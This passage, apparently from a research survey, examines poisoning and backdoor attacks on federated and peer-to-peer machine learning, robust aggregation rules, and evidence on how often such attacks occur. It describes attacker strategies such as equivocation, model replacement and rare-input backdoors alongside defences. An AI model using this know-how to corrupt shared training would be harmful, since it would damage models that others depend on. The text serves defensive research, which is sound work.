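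This argument is weaker for small deployments, where attackers need to buy fewer devices to reach a given percentage. In a population of 34,000, 1% is 340 phones, which cost about $8,500. The argument also assumes that the operator can keep out fake accounts. Fang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can register many fake devices may control a large share of the devices, a particular concern in training runs that anyone may join.

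### Tests at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their argument by simulating 34,000 learners with handwritten characters from FEMNIST, 5,000 with shopping records and 1,000 with CIFAR-10 images. Only 25 or 50 learners took part in each round. The attacks included those of Baruch, Fang and their colleagues, and stronger ones they designed for the study.

With plain averaging on FEMNIST, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points when 0.01% of the learners sent arbitrary updates, and by about 5 points when 0.1% had false data. These figures come from the paper's evaluation section, but its introduction gives losses of 10 and 2 points for the same two cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

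Simple defences reduced the loss to less than 1 point at these shares on all three datasets. Norm bounding, which shortens long updates before averaging them, worked about as well as the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several contributions. It needs far less computation than Multi-Krum. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of learners sending arbitrary updates, norm bounding lost less than 5 points and the other two rules lost nothing.

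False data did more harm when corrupted learners could add huge numbers of mislabelled examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how much data each learner may use. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, when up to 1% of the learners were corrupted and each corrupted learner had 1,000 times the usual amount of data, false data had a negligible effect even under plain averaging.

The researchers conclude that production systems with many devices are highly robust to untargeted attacks, even with plain averaging. Their evidence is more convincing for norm bounding than for plain averaging. When 0.01% of learners are corrupted and 50 learners take part in each round, a corrupted learner takes part only about once in 200 rounds, or two or three times in the whole FEMNIST run. Under plain averaging, a single large enough update from that learner can destroy the model. The researchers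 report the best accuracy reached in any round, so a model that was accurate before such an update still gets a good score.

A production round may include as many as 5,000 devices. If 0.01% of devices are corrupted, about 39% of such rounds would contain at least one corrupted device, and plain averaging would not protect the model in any of them. Norm bounding caps the length of each update, so replacing one of 5,000 equally weighted updates can move the average by at most 0.04% of that cap. The CIFAR-10 result at this share is hard to interpret because 0.01% of 1,000 learners is less than one learner.

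Random selection can hurt a server when the corrupted share is larger. If 20% of a large population is corrupted and the server picks ten learners per round, at least five of them will be corrupted in about one round in 30. The median and the trimmed mean have no guarantee in such a round, even though 80% of the population is honest.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, in small groups of organisations, false data from users had almost no effect even under plain averaging, because honest users and organisations outnumbered the corrupted ones. They didn't test organisations that send arbitrary updates. They argue that banks and hospitals are bound by contracts, run professionally maintained software and face legal liability, so an attacker would struggle to control one for long. This is a good reason to expect few deliberate attacks, but software faults can also corrupt updates.

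### Backdoors under practical constraints

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that a targeted attack may need fewer corrupted learners than an attack on overall accuracy, because it aims for a narrower result. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors with TFLlib, a program they wrote to simulate attacks under more practical conditions. They used 100 learners and added several constraints.

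- The server picks ten learners at random in each round, so the attackers can't choose when to take part.
- Between 1% and 10% of the learners are corrupted.
- Corrupted learners can see one another's earlier updates but not those of honest learners.
- They may not multiply their updates to gain more influence.
- Learners have uneven data, computers of different speeds and unreliable connections, so some train for less time or fail to deliver their updates.

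These constraints rule out much of what earlier attacks assumed. About 70 of the 100 learners would have to be corrupted for a 99% chance that at least four of the ten selected are. Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attack over five consecutive rounds has a probability of only 1 in 100,000, but that figure applies to one particular learner. If ten corrupted learners work together, the chance that at least one of them takes part in every one of five given rounds is about 13%.

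The researchers averaged each backdoor's success over the last tenth of training, because success in the final round alone can be luck. Several attacks worked almost perfectly on many datasets under idealised conditions, but results depended much more on the data under the practical constraints.

On Texas100, a set of hospital records, three attacks became much less effective: one that splits the trigger among several corrupted learners, one called Neurotoxin that is meant to make backdoors last longer, and model replacement. The drop was inevitable for model replacement, because it works by multiplying updates. EdgeCase, an attack that targets rare inputs, remained consistently effective, probably because honest updates seldom correct the model's answers to them.

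Several attacks also remained effective on CIFAR-10 photographs, film reviews and news articles. On shopping records, the split trigger worked well at one proportion of corrupted learners, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that proportion, which an operator would probably notice. Adding more corrupted learners didn't always make an attack stronger.

The study therefore supports a moderate view of some backdoors but not all. The shares it tested are still 10 to 1,000 times those that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. The server used plain averaging with no defence, so the results don't show whether norm bounding would have stopped the attacks that remained effective. The published results also leave out attacks on overall accuracy.

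*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of 10 attacks and 21 defences, likewise found that several popular attacks and defences did worse than their inventors had reported. Some attacks need so much extra training that a time limit on each round could exclude them. The benchmark also favours a large pool of learners and a low server learning rate, which means applying only a small part of each combined update. However, the low rate slows honest learning as well.

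Uneven data don't necessarily weaken attacks. *HYDRA-FL* (2024) cites research that found poisoning more successful when learners' data differ strongly, because corrupted models can be harder to distinguish from honest ones that have drifted apart. Fang and colleagues saw the same tendency for the median and the trimmed mean. Chen and colleagues changed the data, the devices, the connections and the attackers' opportunities together, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of uneven data. Uneven data may have helped the attackers while random selection and lost connections hindered them.

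### Incidents and laboratory demonstrations

Many laboratory studies have examined poisoning. *SoK* (2025), for example, compares 15 attacks with 17 defences in 2,040 settings. These experiments show what corrupted learners could do, but they do not measure how often anyone has tried to corrupt a deployed system.

Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020) wrote in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* that there had been almost no prominent media stories about major poisoning incidents, and that concern among organisations was fairly low. Their remark about media stories is six years old and concerns only press coverage, so it doesn't establish how many attacks had happened by then or have happened since. The reports on open training runs don't establish this either, because their counts of rejected updates or machines don't separate attacks from ordinary faults.

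Evidence about practitioners is also indirect. The shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues use reflect expert judgement. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms for federated learning, of which only three offer a robust rule such as Krum or Bulyan. Developers of the others may see little threat, or they may find that these rules reduce accuracy too much or need too much computation. Surveying operators about whether they have looked for corrupted updates, and what they found, would be more informative.

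Research on defences also differs from practice. DIPPER Lab, a research group in Ghana, reviewed 140 studies of defences for networks of small connected devices and found that many of the defences rely on idealised assumptions, such as identical devices and perfect connections. Unrealistic tests can therefore overstate how well defences work, as well as how dangerous attacks are.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a laboratory attack with data from 247 real computers. Each computer counted which programs had started which others, and a server added up the counts to identify unusual combinations, which can indicate an intrusion. The researchers controlled one computer's report and tried to make a suspicious combination look more normal.

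In one test, the researchers added 9,047 invented events to that report, and the system lowered its rating of the combination from 50 to 30 on a scale where higher ratings mean greater suspicion. An average computer reported about 91,000 events a day, and the whole group reported over 22 million. The change was small enough to pass for ordinary variation between updates. Another test needed about 345,000 invented events to lower a rating from 40 to 10, and the researchers thought that monitoring would catch a change of that size.

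This was a demonstration, not an incident, but it shows that one contributor in 247 can be enough for a targeted change. A limit on each computer's contribution would help only against the larger attack, because any limit high enough to allow an average day's report would also allow 9,047 false events.

### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

The server can't access the learners' data, and sometimes it can't access their individual updates either. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects privacy, the server can compute only the sum of the updates. If five updates add up to 50, each learner may have sent 10, or one may have sent 50 and the others 0. Anyone investigating a suspected attack later would have no individual updates to examine. Of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues list, four offer secure aggregation. On the others, the server can access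 individual updates but might not store them.

A loss of accuracy is hard to recognise without an unharmed model for comparison. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a service that could have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% because of an attack. Its operator may believe this is the best possible result. A competitor could benefit from the loss without anyone noticing its cause.

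Targeted changes may be even harder to notice. In the digit experiment by Baruch and colleagues, a backdoor worked on every image with the trigger, but accuracy with the trimmed mean was still 95.3%, compared with 96.1% for plain averaging without an attack.

Suppose operators discover and publish one attack in 20, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no reports would then be about 60% after ten attacks, but only 0.6% after a hundred. On this assumption, a lack of reports is evidence against very frequent attacks but hardly any evidence against occasional ones. If operators discovered and published only one attack in 1,000, even a hundred attacks would probably produce no reports.

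### Evidence that would favour each view

Operators could make the lack of reported attacks more informative by testing their monitoring. They could secretly corrupt a few of their own devices in a copy of the system and see whether their staff notice. Finding no attacks in the real system would favour the moderate view if the staff caught nearly all the planted ones, but would mean little if they missed most of them.

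Audits of stored updates would also help if they cover enough learners. If a reliable audit of 3,000 randomly chosen learners finds no corruption, the corrupted share is probably below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the share is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 learners. An audit that catches only half of the corrupted learners would need to cover twice as many learners.

A confirmed attack in which one party controlled a tenth or more of the learners would support the worst-case view, as would evidence that attackers can cheaply register accounts that pass the operator's checks. Groups of accounts whose updates keep shifting the model in the same direction would also be a warning sign, although honest learners with similar data can produce the same pattern. Evidence from operators that each extra account is expensive to obtain and that a limit on update length remains effective over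 long training runs would support the moderate view.

Experiments could also narrow the disagreement. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested realistic shares of corrupted learners but only attacks on overall accuracy, while Chen and colleagues reported results for backdoors but at much higher shares and without a defence. A new experiment could test backdoors against norm bounding with thousands of learners per round and at most 0.1% of them corrupted, which neither study did. If rare-input attacks such as EdgeCase still worked in that test, even a large phone network would need more than a limit on update length.

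## Whether peers can combine models without a server

Without a server, each peer combines its neighbours' models with its own, and a corrupted peer can send each neighbour a different model, which is known as equivocation. Suppose two honest peers hold the numbers 0 and 10, and each takes the median of its own number, the other's number and one sent by a corrupted peer. If the corrupted peer sends 0 to the first and 10 to the second, the medians are 0 and 10, so the honest peers never get closer. A server would receive one number from the corrupted peer and give both honest peers the same median.

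Honest peers also need to keep their models close together because a gradient computed at one model may be useless for improving another.

Corrupted peers can also outnumber the honest neighbours of one peer even when they are rare in the whole network. If three of 100 peers are corrupted and an honest peer's five neighbours include all three, most of the models it receives come from corrupted peers. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, therefore measure corruption by the weight that honest peers give to corrupted neighbours, much as Peng and colleagues do with the local contamination rate.

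### Agreeing on an approximate average

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) shows that training among peers is equivalent to a simpler problem called averaging agreement. Each honest peer starts with a vector and ends with a new one. D is the largest distance between any two honest peers' starting vectors. For any whole number N, a deterministic method must guarantee two things.

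- The final honest vectors are at most D/2ᴺ apart.
- Their average is at most C·D from the average of the honest starting vectors.

The peers can therefore get arbitrarily close to one another, but their common value may be wrong by an amount that depends on the method's averaging constant, C. An older problem, approximate agreement, also requires every final vector to lie within the region spanned by the honest starting vectors. With f corrupted peers and d parameters, that takes more than f(d + 2) peers in total, so a model with a million parameters needs over a million peers to tolerate one corrupted peer. Averaging agreement drops this requirement, so the number of peers it needs doesn't depend on d.

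Any method for averaging agreement can be used for training.

1. All peers start from the same parameters.
2. In round t, each peer computes a gradient on its own data.
3. The peers run averaging agreement on the gradients, which reduces the distances between them by a factor of at least t.
4. Each peer takes a step with its resulting gradient.
5. The peers run averaging agreement on their parameters, which at least halves the distances between their models.
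6. After the last round, all peers return their models from the same randomly chosen round.

Step 5 stops small differences from building up. With enough rounds, the honest models end up as close together as desired, and the gradient of the average honest loss at the average of these models has length at most about C·K, where K is the largest distance between two honest learners' gradients at the same parameters. Since K must be finite, the guarantee doesn't cover the least-squares example with inputs 1 and 0.

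Conversely, averaging agreement can be written as a training problem in which each peer has the loss ‖θ − xᵢ‖², where xᵢ is its starting vector. The average loss is lowest at the average of the starting vectors, so a method that trains well also solves averaging agreement, with almost the same C. Any limit on averaging agreement is therefore also a limit on training.

### Thirteen peers or seven

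El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two methods for networks in which every peer can reach every other and messages may take any length of time. A peer can't wait for all n vectors, because corrupted peers may never send theirs, so it continues once it has n − f.

Minimum-diameter averaging needs n ≥ 6f + 1, which is 13 peers for f = 2. Each exchange works as follows.

1. Every peer sends its vector to all the others and collects 11 vectors.
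2. It finds the 9 of these 11 whose largest distance from one another is smallest.
3. It averages those 9.

At least 9 of the 11 vectors are honest, so the chosen ones are at most D apart. Any two honest peers choose at least 7 honest vectors each. There are only 11 honest vectors in all, so the peers share at least 3, which cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. In the worst case, this leaves four pairs of honest vectors up to D apart and two pairs of corrupted vectors up to 2D apart. The averages then differ by at most (4D + 4D)/9, or 8D/9, so six exchanges at least halve the original distance. With 12 peers, each would average 8 vectors and two peers could share only 2, so the bound would be 8D/8, or D, and the averages might get no closer.

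The other method prevents equivocation through reliable broadcast and needs n ≥ 3f + 1, which is 7 peers for f = 2. In the standard form, peers repeat each vector they receive to everyone, and an honest peer accepts a vector only after five of the seven have repeated it. For two honest peers to accept different vectors from the same sender, at least three peers would have to repeat both, and only the two corrupted peers would do that. With six peers, an honest peer could count on only the four honest peers to repeat a vector, and two groups of four might share only the two corrupted peers.

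A further exchange ensures that any two honest peers have at least five vectors in common. Every peer then takes the trimmed mean of the vectors it has accepted. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no method works with 3f or fewer peers when message delays are unlimited.

The table compares the two methods. Its values for C come from the paper's formulas. Its message count for reliable broadcast uses the estimate of about n³ from *Collaborative Learning as an Agreement Problem* (El-Mhamdi, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper.

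| | Minimum-diameter averaging | Reliable broadcast with trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Peers needed | 6f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Peers needed for f = 2 | 13 | 7 |
| Messages per exchange, 13 peers | 156 | about 2,200 |
| Proven C, f = 2, 13 peers | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Proven C, f = 2, 102 peers | 0.07 | 0.8 |

Minimum-diameter averaging always needs fewer messages, but its proven accuracy is better only when corrupted peers are a small minority. With 102 peers, its C of 0.07 is close to 0.04, the lowest value any method can guarantee. However, the computation needed to find the most compact group can grow exponentially with the number of vectors. A faster version drops the f vectors farthest from the peer's own, but it needs 7f + 1 peers and assumes that honest peers can trust their own data.

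If all messages arrive within a known time, the thresholds fall to 4f + 1 and 2f + 1, or 9 and 5 peers for f = 2. The lower threshold requires a broadcast that prevents equivocation even when nearly half of the peers are corrupted. In the example with three peers, this would require signed messages, so that the two honest peers could compare what they received and prove that the third had sent two different numbers.

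El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the methods' speed with ten peers and f = 1, using an image network with about 23 million parameters. In the versions for learners with different data, minimum-diameter averaging was 4.8 times slower than plain averaging between peers, and the other method was 49.5 times slower. The versions for similar data, which need fewer exchanges, were 1.5 and 21.7 times slower, respectively. The researchers hadn't optimised their code, and these tests didn't measure resistance to attack.

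### Local trimming and clipped gossip

In many networks, each peer can reach only a few others. Sensors, for example, may reach only nearby devices. *BRIDGE* (2019) trains models using local trimming, in which each peer repeatedly takes the trimmed mean of its neighbours' parameters and then takes a gradient step on its own data.

Gossip is the usual name for repeated averaging between neighbours. In clipped gossip, the method of He and colleagues, each peer first takes a gradient step with local momentum and exchanges models with its neighbours. It then updates its model xᵢ by

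xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ) · min(1, τ/‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖),

where wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives neighbour j. As *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) explains, the peer projects every model it receives onto a ball of radius τ around its own. This is centred clipping with the peer's own model as the centre.

Trimming needs many connections because it can discard honest messages. Under the definition in *Iterative Approximate Consensus in the presence of Byzantine Link Failures* (2014), one group can influence another only if some member of the second has at least f + 1 incoming links from the first. With f or fewer, all of them could carry false values. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012) proves that a condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient for peers to agree on a single number by repeated exchanges. After any f peers are removed, for any two separate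 groups among the rest, at least one group must have a member with at least f + 1 incoming links from remaining peers outside that group. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) describes a related condition for training, which is meant to prevent corrupted peers from isolating any group of honest peers during trimming.

Clipped gossip uses part of every message, so a single link can carry information between groups. The method requires the honest peers to be connected to one another without going through corrupted ones. Their spectral gap γ, which is 0 for a disconnected network and 1 for a fully connected one, measures how quickly plain averaging would bring their models together. The guarantee holds if δ, the largest total weight that any honest peer gives to corrupted neighbours, is small compared with γ². The squared gradient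 that remains after long training is then of the order of δG²/γ², so halving γ makes this bound four times as large.

### One corrupted peer between two groups

Suppose four honest peers, A1 to A4, are all connected to one another and each hold the value 0. Four other honest peers, B1 to B4, are also all connected to one another and each hold 10. The only direct link between the two groups joins A1 and B1. A corrupted peer, Z, is connected to both A1 and B1. The average of the honest peers' values is 5. A1 and B1 give each neighbour a weight of 1/6.

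With plain averaging, Z can send A1 the value 6,000 and move it to about 1,002 in one exchange.

With local trimming and f = 1, A1 receives 0 from the rest of its group, 10 from B1 and some value from Z. If Z sends 0, A1 drops the 10 along with one of the zeros and stays at 0. B1 likewise stays at 10 if Z sends it 10. The groups would remain apart even without Z, because A1 would still drop B1's value as the highest.

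Clipped gossip with a radius of 3 does better against a mild attack. B1 pulls A1 up by 3/6, or 0.5, in the first exchange, and the change spreads to the rest of group A. If Z keeps sending 0 to A1 and 10 to B1, the groups settle at about 3 and 7. But Z can instead send A1 a value 3 below A1's own and B1 a value 3 above B1's own. This cancels the pull that A1 and B1 have on each other, so neither group moves. With a fixed radius, Z could also send both of them values 3 above their own in every exchange and slowly drag all eight peers upwards without limit. The radius therefore has to shrink as the honest peers come together.

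He and colleagues use a similar network to prove that no rule can always succeed. Suppose Z pretends to speak for a group that doesn't exist. Group A holds 0, and its two outside links appear to lead to one group that holds 0 and another that holds 10. If Z invented the group with 10, the honest average is 0. If Z invented the other group, the honest average is 5. The peers in A receive the same messages in both cases, so their answer is wrong by at least 2.5 in one of them. Making the honest groups larger doesn't help, even though the corrupted share of the network then approaches zero.

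In an experiment with two such groups and no corrupted peers, one group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. The trimmed mean and the geometric median reached only 50% accuracy, because each group discarded what the other had learned. Clipped gossip performed about as well as plain averaging. One extra link between the groups raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286 and made clipped gossip converge faster, but the trimmed mean and the geometric median stayed at 50%. He and colleagues recommend adding random links to poorly connected networks.

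### How much corruption gossip can tolerate

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, found a limit that depends on the algebraic connectivity μ of the honest network. Suppose each honest peer holds a number, and these numbers average zero and their squares sum to one. If every link has a weight of 1, μ is the smallest possible sum of the squared differences across all links. For the two groups of four, μ is only about 0.35, because one group can hold positive numbers and the other negative ones, and only one link joins the groups. Linking each member of A to a different member of B raises μ to 2, and linking all eight peers to one another raises it to 8.

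Let b be the largest number of corrupted neighbours that any honest peer has. If 2b ≥ μ, no method can guarantee that an exchange brings the honest peers closer to their original average on every network with these values of μ and b. In a fully connected network, the guarantee requires that fewer than a third of the peers be corrupted. A particular network may tolerate more corrupted peers, because the proof only shows that each method fails on some network with the same μ and b.

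The researchers' method is a form of clipped gossip in which each peer measures how far its neighbours' models are from its own and uses the 2b-th largest distance as the radius. The guarantee holds if 4b < μ, which in a fully connected network means that fewer than a fifth of the peers are corrupted. With eight honest peers, the guarantee covers one corrupted peer, while the impossibility result applies to four or more. Whether a practical rule can handle two or three is still open.

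This is a clear improvement on the earlier theory of clipped gossip, whose condition is much stricter in large, sparse networks. That theory also uses information about which neighbours are honest to set the radius. The experiments by He and colleagues used a practical radius that their proof doesn't cover.

Even under the new guarantee, reaching agreement can reduce accuracy. With eight fully connected honest peers and one corrupted peer, a single exchange at least halves the average squared distance from the honest mean, but it can also shift that mean. After many exchanges the honest peers agree, but the bound only limits the squared error of their common value to eight times the initial spread. With 50 honest peers, the limit is 0.38 times the spread.

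### Choosing neighbours by their loss

A peer can also use its own data to test the models it receives. In *Resilient Peer-to-peer Learning based on Adaptive Aggregation* (Bhowmick and Koutsoukos, 2025), each peer computes the loss of every neighbour's model on its own data and discards models with a higher loss than its own model. It then weights the remaining models, including its own, in proportion to one divided by their loss. If a peer's own model has a loss of 0.5 and its neighbours' models have losses of 0.25, 0.4 and 2, the peer discards the last. The other two get weights of about 0.47 and 0.29, and its own model gets 0.24.

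The paper claims resilience against any number of corrupted neighbours. Its theorem concerns each peer's loss on its own data, which a peer could also make small by training alone, and assumes that all peers start near a good model. The theorem therefore doesn't show that peers learn from one another or reach a common model, so the claim only seems to contradict the limits for gossip. The method had the highest accuracy under all four attacks in tests with 13 of 30 peers corrupted on an activity-recognition task and 3 of 10 on two other tasks.

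*Collaborative Learning as an Agreement Problem* raises a more general objection to loss tests. A corrupted peer can design a model that has a low loss on one honest peer's incomplete data but works badly elsewhere. Honest models can also fail the test. For example, a peer whose data includes only the digits 0 to 4 would probably reject a model trained on 5 to 9.

*FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested loss-based selection with 100 peers in a ring, 33 of them corrupted. Each peer trained in turn and sent its model to the next 66 peers over links that added random noise to every parameter. Each honest peer used three steps to combine the 66 models it had received.

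1. It compared each model with the coordinate-wise median and discarded those that differed mainly in a single parameter.
2. It measured the loss of the remaining models on a small batch of its own data and kept the 33 with the lowest loss.
3. It averaged these and trained from the result, with a penalty for moving far from it.

The first step was necessary because, in one attack, the attacker averaged the honest models, changed one parameter by a large amount, and sent the result. Averaging had removed much of the noise, so this false model could still have a lower loss than any honest one.

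The researchers compared FedSharp with Basil, which keeps only the model with the lowest loss. When the attackers sent random parameters, FedSharp recognised 94.8% of MNIST digits with evenly divided data and 93.5% with unevenly divided data, while Basil recognised 29.4% and 35.0%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, FedSharp's accuracy ranged from 32.8% to 48.8% across both attacks and both ways of dividing the data.

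Noise caused most of Basil's deterioration under the random-parameter attack. Basil rejected all the false models and deteriorated in much the same way when no peers were corrupted. Its accuracy on the digits over noise-free links was at most 1.3 percentage points higher than FedSharp's over noisy links, despite the 33 corrupted peers. The experiment suggests that loss tests can work with a third of the peers corrupted, but it shows little about sparse networks, because each peer received models from two thirds of the others. FedSharp also took five local steps per turn while Basil took one, and the results come from a single run.

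### What peers pay to do without a server

If a server combines the models, training stops when the server breaks down, and no aggregation rule protects learners from a server that sends them false results. Without a server, however, no single party sends everyone the same result. To tolerate two corrupted learners (f = 2), the median on a trusted server needs 5 learners in total, while the methods for peers with unlimited message delays need 7 or 13, all able to reach one another.

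In theory, training without a server need not take many more rounds. From their convergence rates, He and colleagues conclude that fully connected peers can do without a trusted server and lose little speed. But the slowdowns that El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured show that exchanging messages within each round can still take a lot of time. In sparse networks, the positions of corrupted peers matter as well as their number, and an operator who doesn't know which peers are corrupted can't compute how well the honest ones are connected.

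Peers also need a way to keep out fake accounts. He and colleagues note that solutions without a central authority sometimes rely on blockchains. Gauntlet runs on a blockchain, but it still depends on validators.

A compromise is to run several copies of the server. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe an earlier system, ByzSGD, that tolerates corruption in up to a third of the server copies and up to a third of the learners. Different organisations could each run a copy, so that no single organisation controlled the result. However, ByzSGD assumes that all learners draw their data from the same distribution.
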